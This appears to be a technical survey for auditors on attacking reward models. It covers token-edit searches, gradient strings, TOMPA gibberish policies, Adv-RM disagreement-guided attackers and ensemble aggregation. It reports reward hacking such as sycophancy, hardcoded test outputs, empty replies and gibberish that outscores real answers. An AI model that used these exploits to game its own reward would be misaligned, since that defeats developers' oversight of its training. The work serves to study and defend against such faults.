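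Limiting the choice to five tokens keeps the damage small either way, but the results can still look odd. One prompt in the dataset asks how to attack a financial institution's computers for profit. The chosen and rejected responses both give advice, and score 3.28 and 2.08 respectively. REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which scored −1.21. The misspellings could come from the wrong sign, or from the search itself, since they may be an effective way to lower the score.

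Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random perturbation and with prompting a language model to change a named attribute of the response. REFORM's main advantage was in finding false negatives, which are good responses with low scores. It did clearly better there than the two alternatives, which mostly failed. The alternatives also worked for finding bad responses with high scores, where Pathmanathan and Huang claim only reasonable results for REFORM. REFORM's retraining stage uses both kinds of error.

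### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Access to the target | Main cost | Readability of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edits | Scores | Up to 131,072 scores per response | Scrambled text |
| Masked-model swaps | Scores | Same limit, but usually fewer steps | Often readable |
| HotFlip | Scores and gradients | About 24 GPU hours to test one 3-billion-parameter model | Mostly nonsense |
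| Sentence insertion | None to create, scores to check | One score per altered response | Readable but off-topic |
| TextFooler | Scores | 50 or 100 variants per response | Close to the original |
| Optimised token string | Gradients | 1,000 updates, after which the string can be reused | An odd string attached to normal text |
| REFORM | Scores | Five scores per token, plus two language models to propose tokens | Often readable, with some garbled spelling |

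Masked-model swaps are the best starting point for most audits of ordinary reward models. They need only scores, had the highest success rate in Tamber and colleagues' tests, and often leave text that a person can check. An attack on the ordinary model takes 48.6 steps on average, which requires about 12,400 scores. That is manageable when the model runs on the auditor's own hardware but could be expensive through a paid service.

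Random edits are easier to set up because they need no second model, but their results are much harder to read and they can take far more changes. In the example attacks that Tamber and colleagues print for the guide to a slur generator, random edits needed 4,295 changes, while HotFlip needed 371 and masked-model swaps needed 195. The main experiment allowed at most 512 steps.

Gradient access helped little in the beam search against reward models, so the 24 hours that HotFlip took are hard to justify there. Gradients are more useful for finding a reusable string, especially for a process reward model that scores a solution by its last step. The auditor runs that search once and can then add the string to thousands of wrong solutions to see how many the target accepts. REFORM makes the most sense when the auditor also suspects that the target scores good answers too low and suitable language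 models are already available to propose the tokens.

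## Training a policy to raise one reward model's score

Editing and guided decoding start a new search for every response. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning to train a language model, the policy, to write exploits. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, the target scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely, so each round builds on what worked before. The attacker needs only the target's scores, because the update uses the policy's gradients, not the target's.

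Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of the algorithms that favour responses scoring above the average for their prompt. If G responses score R₁ to R_G, response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the G scores) / (standard deviation of the G scores)

The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the 5 went to an excellent answer or an exploit. If all four score the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so it must sample its first exploit by chance.

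*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalises this indifference for the case where a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, accuracy is p(1 − q), but training maximises only p. Suppose p rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The average reward triples, but accuracy stays at 27%.

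### Training well past the best point

The simplest attack is to run ordinary RLHF for too long. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulated setting, the policy reached its best gold reward after 50 steps. They trained it for 150 steps and used its responses as attacks. Only 2.85% of training prompts and 1.34% of test prompts yielded a response that passed the strict test, mostly because the responses were still good.

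A rate of 1.34% is about two of the 128 test prompts, and the starting model might reach a similar rate without any attack. If its gold rewards are normally distributed, 2.5% of its answers fall more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Perhaps at most half of those would also score above average on the target, for a rate of around 1%.

Ordinary training is therefore a weak test of robustness. Bukharin and colleagues' purpose-trained attacker passed the strict test on every test prompt, so there were exploits that the longer run mostly missed. A good result from one run is evidence only about the policy, penalty and number of steps used. A different starting model or a lower penalty could change the outcome.

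Longer training runs of 240 steps did slightly better against three widely used reward models. Human raters using the standard test confirmed 18% to 24% of these attacks. That rate was about the same as for TextFooler's synonym swaps on two of the reward models and higher on the third.

The strict test also looks only for terrible individual responses, so it can miss other damage from ordinary training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured specific faults before and after training with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible software tests by cheating, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs.

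| Measure | Before training | PPO | PPO with drift penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Response length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 |
| Gaming rate in code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |

The policy became much more helpful by their measure, but also about twice as sycophantic. A single quality score could easily show this as an improvement, so an auditor who uses ordinary training as a test should measure specific faults throughout the run.

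This method works best when the true reward is easy to compute. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy that explains decisions made by rules written as code. A program can determine exactly whether each reason in an explanation mattered to the decision. The researchers trained the policy against deliberately flawed checkers while the exact checker scored every output, so they could see the two scores diverge step by step. Against a checker that tested only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, the policy padded its explanations with extra reasons, as the researchers had predicted. In every replication, it earned less true reward than a control policy trained on the exact score. The padding also appeared on real rule sets, where an aggregate accuracy measure did not reveal it.

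### TOMPA: searching outside readable text

A policy that begins with fluent text tends to stay near it, so ordinary training rarely explores gibberish. TOMPA, which Zhang and colleagues used to produce meaningless text, gets round this by scrambling what the policy writes before the target sees it:

1. The policy writes a fluent response, which is a sequence of token numbers.
2. A fixed mapping replaces each number with another.
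3. The target's tokenizer, which converts between numbers and text, turns the result into a string, now gibberish.
4. The target scores that string as an answer to the original prompt.
5. GRPO uses the score to update the policy on the tokens it originally wrote.

The mapping never changes during training, so the policy can learn to control the gibberish. If the mapping turns "the" into a fragment of computer code and "is" into an Arabic word, a policy that learns to write "the is the is" produces text that alternates between the code and the Arabic word. Zhang and colleagues also set the drift penalty to zero, so the policy isn't penalized for moving away from normal writing to raise the score.

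They tried two mappings. In the identity mapping, the token numbers stay the same, but the policy (Qwen3-8B) and the target use different tokenizers, so the same number stands for different text. Numbers too large for the target's vocabulary become its last valid number. In the random permutation, the policy (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) shares the target's tokenizer, and the mapping scrambles the text by shuffling the vocabulary. Training used 10,000 prompts from real user conversations, and the test used 100 other prompts with eight responses each.

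The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

| Text scored by the Llama target | Average score | Responses that beat GPT-5's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| 2,048 random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Random permutation, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Identity mapping, after training | 33.64 | 97.6% |
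| Random permutation, after training | 43.78 | 100% |

The score in the last row is 26.3 points above GPT-5's average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap predicts that people would prefer GPT-5's answer to the gibberish about 4 times in a trillion.

Both mappings also produced gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers on a second target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. One example mixes Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and programming terms. It scores 21.38, while GPT-5's answer to the same prompt scores 9.44.

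The TOMPA policy was slow to find high-scoring gibberish. Against the Llama target, its average score rose slowly for about 500 steps and then quickly, so an auditor who stopped at step 500 might have called the reward model robust. Each step scored eight responses to each of 64 prompts, for a total of 768,000 scores over 1,500 steps. That is about as many scores as 62 of Tamber and colleagues' masked-model searches use, on average, against an ordinary reward model. But once the TOMPA policy is trained, it can attack new prompts without further search.

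When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the identity-mapping attack on the Llama target to 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, well below GPT-5's. At the full 2,048 tokens, it was over 30. They interpret the jump as a failure that depends on length, but cutting a response also removes whatever its last 256 tokens contain. Training also rewarded only complete responses, so it did not push the policy to make shorter versions score well. Moving the final 256 tokens to an earlier position, or training the policy with a lower length limit, would help separate these explanations.

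Many of that attack's responses consist mostly of reserved tokens, which the Llama tokenizer sets aside for special purposes. The rule for numbers outside the vocabulary probably contributes to this. A system that strips reserved tokens before scoring might block such responses. It would be less likely to stop the random permutation, which leaves special tokens where they are and so doesn't turn ordinary words into them.

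### Policies trained against process reward models

Outputs that exploit a process reward model can be readable. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a process reward model's score as the only reward, and tracked how many problems it solved.

| Target | Reward | Accuracy | Typical response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
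| Qwen, 7 billion | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." |

The abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the detailed account of the Skywork run gives the reward only as "above 0.8". An accuracy of 3–4% is about one of that year's 30 problems. A policy this small probably solved very few problems to begin with, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The flat accuracy shows that the reward could rise without the policy getting better at mathematics, but a stronger policy might also have learned some mathematics.

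Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, so adding a step can never raise the score and may lower it. A solution that is just one sentence with no mathematical claim contains nothing to mark wrong, so it gets the maximum score.

For the Skywork policy, Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from style. They had its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition reworded without changing the mathematics, then scored them again. The starting model averaged 0.246, the trained policy 0.641 and the reworded solutions 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. They call the other 57% the content component, but some of it may come from habits that rewording preserves, such as the number of steps or a confident conclusion, rather than from better reasoning.

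*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a policy that failed to solve its assigned problem, then added a different problem that was already solved. The reward model gave the whole response a score of 1.0, while the policy's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks dropped to nearly zero. When the reward included the average score of the steps, the policy wrote more and more steps instead.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two process reward models that share a dataset and model type but were trained differently. A policy trained against the supervised model collapsed around iteration 30 into empty or very short replies. A policy trained against the unsupervised model began exploiting it much later, and its replies stayed longer. When the researchers kept the supervised training procedure but changed the labels to follow the pattern the unsupervised model had learned, the trivial exploits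 disappeared. The labels seem to have mattered more than the procedure.

### Would a normal policy write gibberish?

An obvious objection to TOMPA is that its exploits are irrelevant to real training because no normal policy would write them. The drift penalty supports this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the exploitation of reward-model errors as the reason for the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated what it would cost a policy to use gibberish. They used a gradient-based search to find a string of tokens that scored well on Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model. If a policy uses a string for a small share α of its responses and otherwise behaves like the starting model, which gives the string probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

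α · log(α / q)

The natural logarithm of q was −1,339.7 for their best string. Using it 1% of the time therefore adds 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by only about 0.026. This would increase the KL-penalized objective only if the penalty weight β were below 0.002. Best-of-n selection from about 1.7 million ordinary answers would add the same KL divergence.

TOMPA's exploits gain much more reward per response, but they are also longer. Suppose each of 2,048 tokens adds an average of 5 nats to the penalty before it is multiplied by β. The total is then about 10,200 nats, and a gain of 26 points would outweigh the penalty only if β were below about 0.0026. The true total could be much lower, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models predict repeated patterns easily.

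The objection has some force even without a penalty. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a normal policy would essentially never sample such a string by chance. TOMPA starts with gibberish, but a normal policy would have to reach it gradually, with each change raising the score. The first changes would probably lower the score instead, since remapped text from the untrained TOMPA policy averaged −18.15, far below a good answer.

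However, the penalty argument applies mainly to long strings. An empty reply with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 incurs a penalty of only 9.2 nats, even if the policy uses it every time. Policies find short exploits like this in ordinary training, as the collapse at iteration 30 shows. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw similar exploits of learned verifiers, which judge whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one. Fine-tuning one verifier raised the share of correct answers it recognised on difficult cases from 49% to 62%. But during reinforcement learning, the policy learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The best policy from that run averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the original verifier.

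Developers also don't always use a drift penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, removes it because such models have to move a long way from their starting point. This only partly supports TOMPA's relevance, because DAPO also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, in order to avoid reward hacking. The risk is greatest when a developer drops the penalty but keeps a learned reward model.

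A KL penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and without being any better, by very rarely producing hugely overrated responses. The scores they sampled from two reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and the best string they found scored only 2.24. But sampling can easily miss rare extremes, and TOMPA's results on newer reward models show that a longer search can find extreme errors that random sampling misses.

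On balance, gibberish is good evidence that a reward model's scores are unreliable far from its training data, and weak evidence about what a penalised RLHF run will produce. An auditor who wants to predict such a run can keep the penalty on during the attack. Beigi and colleagues do this with a policy they call the Hacker, which maximises

r(x, y) + λ · log A(x, y) − β · KL(Hacker ‖ starting model)

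Here A is a detector's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, so the Hacker loses reward for exploits that the detector flags. The KL term keeps the Hacker's text plausible. The detector takes the target's internal activations as input, so this attack requires the target's weights as well as its scores.

Readable exploits can also affect behaviour outside the setting where the policy learned them. A Hacker trained only to game coding tasks became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it received no reward for sycophancy. Auditors who study one kind of task should therefore test the trained attacker on other kinds too.

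## Using disagreement between reward models to guide the search

TOMPA and overlong RLHF runs reward the attacker only for a high score from the target, so someone has to judge afterwards whether the responses are bad. In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues replace that judge with a second reward model, here called the comparison model, and train the attacker with both models. The attacker earns the most when the target gives a response an above-average score and the comparison model gives it a very low one. At least one of the two models must be wrong about such a response, and Bukharin and colleagues assume it is the target.

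### The objective and the reward

Let r be the target's score and s the comparison model's score, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simplest version of the idea is to maximise the spread of the two scores, which for two models is proportional to |r − s|, on the condition that

r(x, y) > T(x)

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers to prompt x.

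Bukharin and colleagues rejected this version because both models may score a response highly and differ only over how highly. A response with scores of 5 and 2 has a wide gap but may well be excellent. The plain gap also rewards responses that the comparison model scores far above the target, since the condition applies only to r. They therefore gave the comparison model's score a negative sign and a large weight λ. Under the same condition, the attacker maximises

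average of r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

They tried weights of 8, 10 and 12. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response, including those that miss the threshold, so they split the reward into two cases:

- r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y) if r(x, y) > T(x)
- r(x, y) − C otherwise

The constant C is meant to make missing the threshold worse than any alternative. The paper's appendix sets C to −25, but subtracting −25 would add 25 points to every response that missed the threshold, so the intended penalty must be 25.

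Adv-RM trains with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. It samples four responses per prompt. The table shows one group of four responses with invented scores, a weight of 10 and a threshold of 0.

| Response | r | s | Plain gap | Reward | Reward minus average of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
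| Both scores slightly above average | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −6.2 | 0.4 |
| Only the comparison model scores it low | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 36.0 |
| Misses the threshold | −0.3 | −2 | 1.7 | −25.3 | −25.1 |
| Both scores high | 5 | 2 | 3 | −15 | −11.3 |

With these rewards, training makes the response with scores of 0.5 and −2 much more likely and the response with scores of 5 and 2 less likely, even though the latter has the largest unweighted gap between its scores. With equal weights, it would have received the highest reward, 3. If the code really subtracted −25, the response that misses the threshold would get 24.7, more than any other.

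Even a penalty of 25 doesn't quite do what Bukharin and colleagues intend. A response with scores of 0.1 and 3 passes the threshold but earns −29.9, less than the −25.3 for missing it. This probably does little harm, because the attacker has no use for either response.

A weight of 10 also means that lowering s by 0.1 counts as much as raising r by 1. Once a response is past the threshold, the attacker gains little by raising the target's score further. The target's score still rises in Bukharin and colleagues' training curve, but the method isn't designed to find the responses that the target overrates most. An audit of best-of-n selection would therefore need a higher threshold.

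### What the weight does

A simple model from Afrin and Shihab helps to explain why unequal weights work. They split each reward model's score into the response's true quality q, an error e that all the models share and an error u that belongs to one model:

r = q + e + uᵣ and s = q + e + uₛ

Substituting these into Adv-RM's objective gives

r − λ · s = −(λ − 1) · (q + e) + uᵣ − λ · uₛ

With λ = 1, true quality cancels out and only uᵣ − uₛ remains, so the attacker gains as much from a good response as from a bad one, provided that the models disagree about it. With λ = 10, the expression becomes −9(q + e) + uᵣ − 10uₛ, which rewards low quality directly. Low quality also lowers the target's score, so the response can pass the threshold only if the target makes a large error of its own in the response's favour, which is the kind of exploit the search is meant to find.

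The term −10uₛ has a drawback, because it rewards responses that the comparison model underrates, and these may be good. If the comparison model scores numbered lists too low, for example, the attacker can get a high reward by writing good answers as numbered lists. A high reward in Adv-RM is therefore evidence of an exploit, but not proof.

### The filter and the ablation

After training, Bukharin and colleagues keep a response as an attack only if it passes the threshold and its disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. At this stage they redefine disagreement as r − λs, so whether a response passes the filter depends mostly on whether the comparison model's score, s, is very low. Suppose that λ = 10 and that both models' scores for ordinary answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The standard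 deviation of r − 10s is then √(1 + 100 − 16), or about 9.2, and the cut-off is about 18.1. A response with r = 0.5 passes only if s is below −1.76.

An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much they matter, gave these success rates under the strict test in the gold-model setting:

| Version | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Full Adv-RM | 92.9% |
| Minus filtering | 73.3% |
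| Minus unequal weights | 16.4% |
| Minus reward threshold | 0% |

The paper doesn't say whether the rows are cumulative. If they are, the last row describes a method with no filter, equal weights and no threshold. Otherwise, it describes the full method with only the threshold removed. Filtering adds about 20 percentage points either way. Unequal weights add 57 points if the rows are cumulative and 77 if they aren't, and the threshold adds 16 or 93, respectively.

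A rate of 0% without the threshold makes sense on either reading, because the easiest way to get a low score from the comparison model is to write a terrible response, which the target will usually score low too. The filter makes the attacker look more successful by dropping its failures, without changing what the attacker can write, so a fair report would also give the share of responses that the filter removed.

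### Results with a gold model

In the simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained both the target and the comparison model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer2-Preference, which the gold model had relabelled. The two training runs differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. The attacker also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

On training prompts, 99.3% of attacks passed the standard test and 92.9% passed the strict one. Both rates were 100% on the 128 test prompts. The paper gives a standard error of zero for the test results, but only because the formula always gives zero when every attempt succeeds. With no failures in 128 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. Bukharin and colleagues also presented real answers to other prompts as answers to the current one. None of these fooled the target, so it doesn't accept just any fluent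 text.

Surprisingly, two models this similar disagreed enough to guide the search. Changing the order of the data left each model with errors of its own, and a trained policy could find them on every test prompt. The result gives no information about the errors the two models shared, and models with the same data and base model probably share many.

Training the attacker took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, which is as much compute as Bukharin and colleagues used to train an ordinary RLHF policy.

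### Attacks on three public reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the best reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The attacker again started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so it was far smaller than any of its targets. The percentages are success rates under the standard test, according to each judge.

| Target | Comparison model | Exploit found | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
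| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | An in-house reward model | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Adv-RM was far more effective than TextFooler and overlong RLHF, neither of which succeeded more than 24% of the time against any of these targets, according to the human raters. The difference between 83% and 79% is too small to rank the two Nemotron models, since each figure has a standard error of more than 5 points.

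The success rates also don't measure how bad the exploits are. A response that only repeats the prompt is useless, whereas one without punctuation may still be correct and helpful. Both count as successes if the rater prefers the ordinary answer and the target doesn't. An auditor would treat the Skywork result as much more serious than the 340B result, even if the two rates were equal.

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each target, but its design favours that result. It rewards attacks that the comparison model scores low, which steers the search away from exploits that work on both models. This may also help explain why the attacks transferred weakly at best between the targets. *Reward Auditor* (2025) provides better evidence that weaknesses differ, because it tested 26 reward models with a fixed set of changes to the text and so didn't select for disagreement. Most of the models had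 highly individual patterns of weakness, but nearly all of them did substantially worse after two of the changes, one of which was replacing words with synonyms.

### Why the judges disagreed about the 70B model

For the attacks on the 70B model, the 59-point gap between the human raters and Llama 405B is about nine times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

The 24% may be partly due to the rule that a language-model judge had to prefer the same response in both orders. Llama 405B seems to register fewer preferences than DeepSeek-R1, since its figures for TextFooler's attacks are much lower. But it confirmed 99% and 82% of Adv-RM's attacks on the other two targets under the same rule, so a general tendency to register fewer preferences doesn't explain the 24%.

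The exploit itself may be harder for a language model to penalise. A long answer with gibberish in the middle can be good before and after the gibberish, and Llama 405B may have given the good parts more weight than a human reader would. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which may be why it confirmed 71%.

Shared ancestry is another candidate, because the target and Llama 405B are both Llama models. If they learned similar errors, text that fools one will tend to fool the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The correlation was substantial, and higher for more accurate models, so a stronger judge isn't necessarily more independent of the target.

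A judge's bias toward text from its own model family is a weaker explanation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. But Adv-RM's attacker started from Llama for all three targets, so a bias toward Llama text should have lowered Llama 405B's figures for the other two targets too.

The results for the other attacks favour an explanation based on shared errors, though not one limited to the Llama family. For TextFooler, overlong RLHF and Adv-RM, both language-model judges confirmed fewer attacks on the 70B model than on either of the other targets. For overlong RLHF, for example, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 32% of attacks on Skywork, 7% on the 70B model and 23% on the 340B model. Human raters, however, confirmed more of the overlong RLHF attacks on the 70B model than on the others. The language models'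 judgements may be closer to those of the 70B reward model than to those of the other two.

These explanations are difficult to separate because the paper reports only confirmed attacks. When an attack was not confirmed, Llama 405B may have preferred the exploit in both orders, which would suggest that the exploit fooled it. Its choice may instead have changed with the order, which would suggest that it had no clear preference. An auditor who uses language-model judges should report these two outcomes separately.

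Bukharin and colleagues warn that language-model judges may significantly underestimate Adv-RM's success. The 70B model's results fit that warning, but for the 340B model, the judge Llama 405B gave a slightly higher figure than humans did. So an auditor can't correct for a judge's errors by adding a fixed amount to every result.

### When disagreement indicates poor quality

Adv-RM depends on disagreement being a sign of poor quality. To test this, Bukharin and colleagues compared the gold reward with the disagreement between two reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

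| Responses | Correlation between disagreement and gold reward |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary answers from the starting model | −0.05 |
| Responses from the Adv-RM attacker | −0.70 |

Disagreement accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in gold reward among ordinary answers and about 49% among the attacker's responses (both figures are squared correlations). The target's scores were similar in the two groups, so they don't explain the difference.

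The way the attacker generates its responses explains much of the −0.70 correlation. Training pushes the comparison model's score down while keeping the target's score above a threshold, so a larger disagreement in this group mostly means a lower score from the comparison model. The correlation therefore largely shows that the comparison model and the gold model agree about which of these responses are worst. The attacker's responses also reach higher levels of disagreement, and a correlation is usually easier to detect over a wider range.

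The paper uses the same symbol for the plain spread of the scores and for the weighted difference r − λs, and doesn't specify which one it used here. The plain spread is more likely for the ordinary answers. With a weight λ of about 10, the weighted difference is almost entirely the comparison model's score with its sign reversed, so a correlation of only −0.05 would mean that the comparison model's scores barely distinguished good ordinary answers from bad ones.

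Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding exploits but a poor penalty to apply throughout RLHF, where most responses are ordinary and the penalty would mainly add noise. Afrin and Shihab cite supporting evidence from Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that a reward model ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that choosing new training examples by that uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random. But a near-zero correlation on ordinary answers doesn't rule out a penalty that applies only above a high level of disagreement, where the signal seems much stronger.

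### Exploits that fool both models

Adv-RM can't find exploits that both reward models score highly, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The formula for the attacker's reward steers the search away from them. Suppose a response has a true quality of −3, and both models overrate it by 5 because of a shared error. Both score it 2, so with a weight of 10 the attacker's reward is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18. Training makes this response less likely, even though it is a worse failure than many of the exploits the search finds.

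The table of public targets includes a possible case. The attacks on Skywork and the 340B model used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the comparison model, but that model's own weakness is gibberish in the middle of long text. If either target shares this weakness, the search was unlikely to find it, because the comparison model would not have given the gibberish a low score.

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that every model shares, however many models there are. Each score is the response's quality plus the model's error, so raising the assumed quality by h and lowering every model's assumed error by h leaves the scores and their disagreement unchanged. If ten reward models all give a response 3, its quality could be 3 with no error, or −1 with a shared error of 4. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an additional assumption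 about the errors.

The same problem occurs in ordinary training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which policies trained against ensembles still exploited superficial features that every member rewarded.

The choice of comparison model determines which exploits an audit can find. A copy of the target trained with a different seed is easy to produce, but it shares what the target learned from its data and base model. A model with different data and a different base will expose more of the target's errors. It may also disagree with the target for legitimate reasons, for example because its annotators preferred shorter answers, in which case more of the apparent exploits will be false alarms. Running the search several times with different comparison models helps separate real exploits from false alarms, since a real exploit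 should also get low scores from models that weren't used to find it.

Searches that use only the target's score don't have this blind spot. Zhang and colleagues point out that TOMPA needs no auxiliary reward model, so its reward doesn't penalise text that would also fool other models. They contrast its gibberish with Adv-RM's readable responses, although Adv-RM's exploit against the 70B model isn't fully readable. An auditor can recognise obvious gibberish without a second judge. To catch fluent exploits that fool every available reward model, the auditor needs people to examine responses that all the models score highly, or an exact check where the task allows one.

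That outside check has errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that when an audit measures errors against a single imperfect judge, the judge's random mistakes look exactly like an error that all the reward models share, so the audit could report a large blind spot that is really noise in the judge. Using two judges whose mistakes are independent solves this in theory, because only the reward models' real errors appear in both comparisons. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the two judges work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a learned model. When they compared two learned judges from different families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

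## Attacking the combined score of an ensemble

Adv-RM looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, so its exploits would score poorly against an ensemble of the same two models. For example, a response that scores 0.5 on the target model and −2 on the other has a mean of −0.75 and a minimum of −2. To fool an ensemble, an attacker has to raise the combined score, and the aggregation rule determines how many members the response must fool and by how much.

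### What each rule requires

Suppose three members score three responses to one prompt: a good one, a bad one that only the first member overrates, and a bad one that all three overrate.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good response | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| One-member exploit | 6.0, −0.5, −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.5 | −1.34 |
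| Shared exploit | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.92 |

The one-member exploit beats the good response under the mean and loses under the other two rules. The shared exploit wins under all three.

The mean depends only on the total, so a large error in one member can outweigh low scores from the rest. In this example, any score above 3.9 from the first member would be enough. With four unfooled members instead of two, that score would have to exceed about 6.8. TOMPA's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points on one target. If that target were one of five members with similar scales, the other four could cancel the gain by scoring the gibberish an average of 6.6 points below GPT-5's answers. Random tokens scored about 21 points below those answers on the same target, so even the mean would probably reject the gibberish unless it fooled other members too.

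When the combined score is the minimum of the members' scores, it exceeds 0.9 only if every member scores the exploit above 0.9, and raising any score except the lowest doesn't change it. A response that passes a given threshold under the minimum also passes it under the mean, so the minimum is never easier to fool at the same threshold. However, a good response gets a low combined score if even one member underrates it.

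The standard deviation penalty behaves less intuitively. If a share p of the members score a response L + D and the rest score it L, the combined score is

L + D · (p − √(p(1 − p)))

The bracket is negative when p is below one half, so fooling a minority of members lowers the combined score, and a larger D lowers it further. When more than half are fooled, the combined score rises with D without limit. For example, an exploit with scores of 7.0, 7.0 and −0.5 gets a combined score of 0.96, higher than the good response's 0.92, even though the third member rates the exploit very low.

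A variance penalty closes this gap because it grows with the square of D. The combined score becomes L + pD − λp(1 − p)D², so an attacker can gain at most p / (4λ(1 − p)) by raising D. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.25 points for fooling one member of three and 1 point for fooling two. These limits depend on the scale of the scores, so a λ that works for one ensemble may be far too weak for another. The penalty does not limit the gain when every member's score rises by the same amount.

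### Ordinary optimisation against five members

The main evidence comes from studies that optimised ordinary policies against ensembles, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attack. Coste and colleagues (2023) used small models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, each of the five ensemble members had 44 million in the main runs, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They ran the experiments both with correct labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. They searched using either best-of-n, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or 3,000 steps of PPO.

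In best-of-n sampling, all three aggregation rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold reward above that of the average single model, by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and up to about 75% when they were noisy (the abstract says 70%). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The percentages overstate the gain because they depend on a reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. A prompt-by-prompt comparison is easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts when the ensemble used the mean, 58.3% when it used the minimum and 58.2% when it used the variance penalty, so the rules hardly differed on this measure.

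The ways of combining scores differed more under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy considerably worse. With the smallest members, of 7 million parameters, and noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean beat policies trained on single models only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty.

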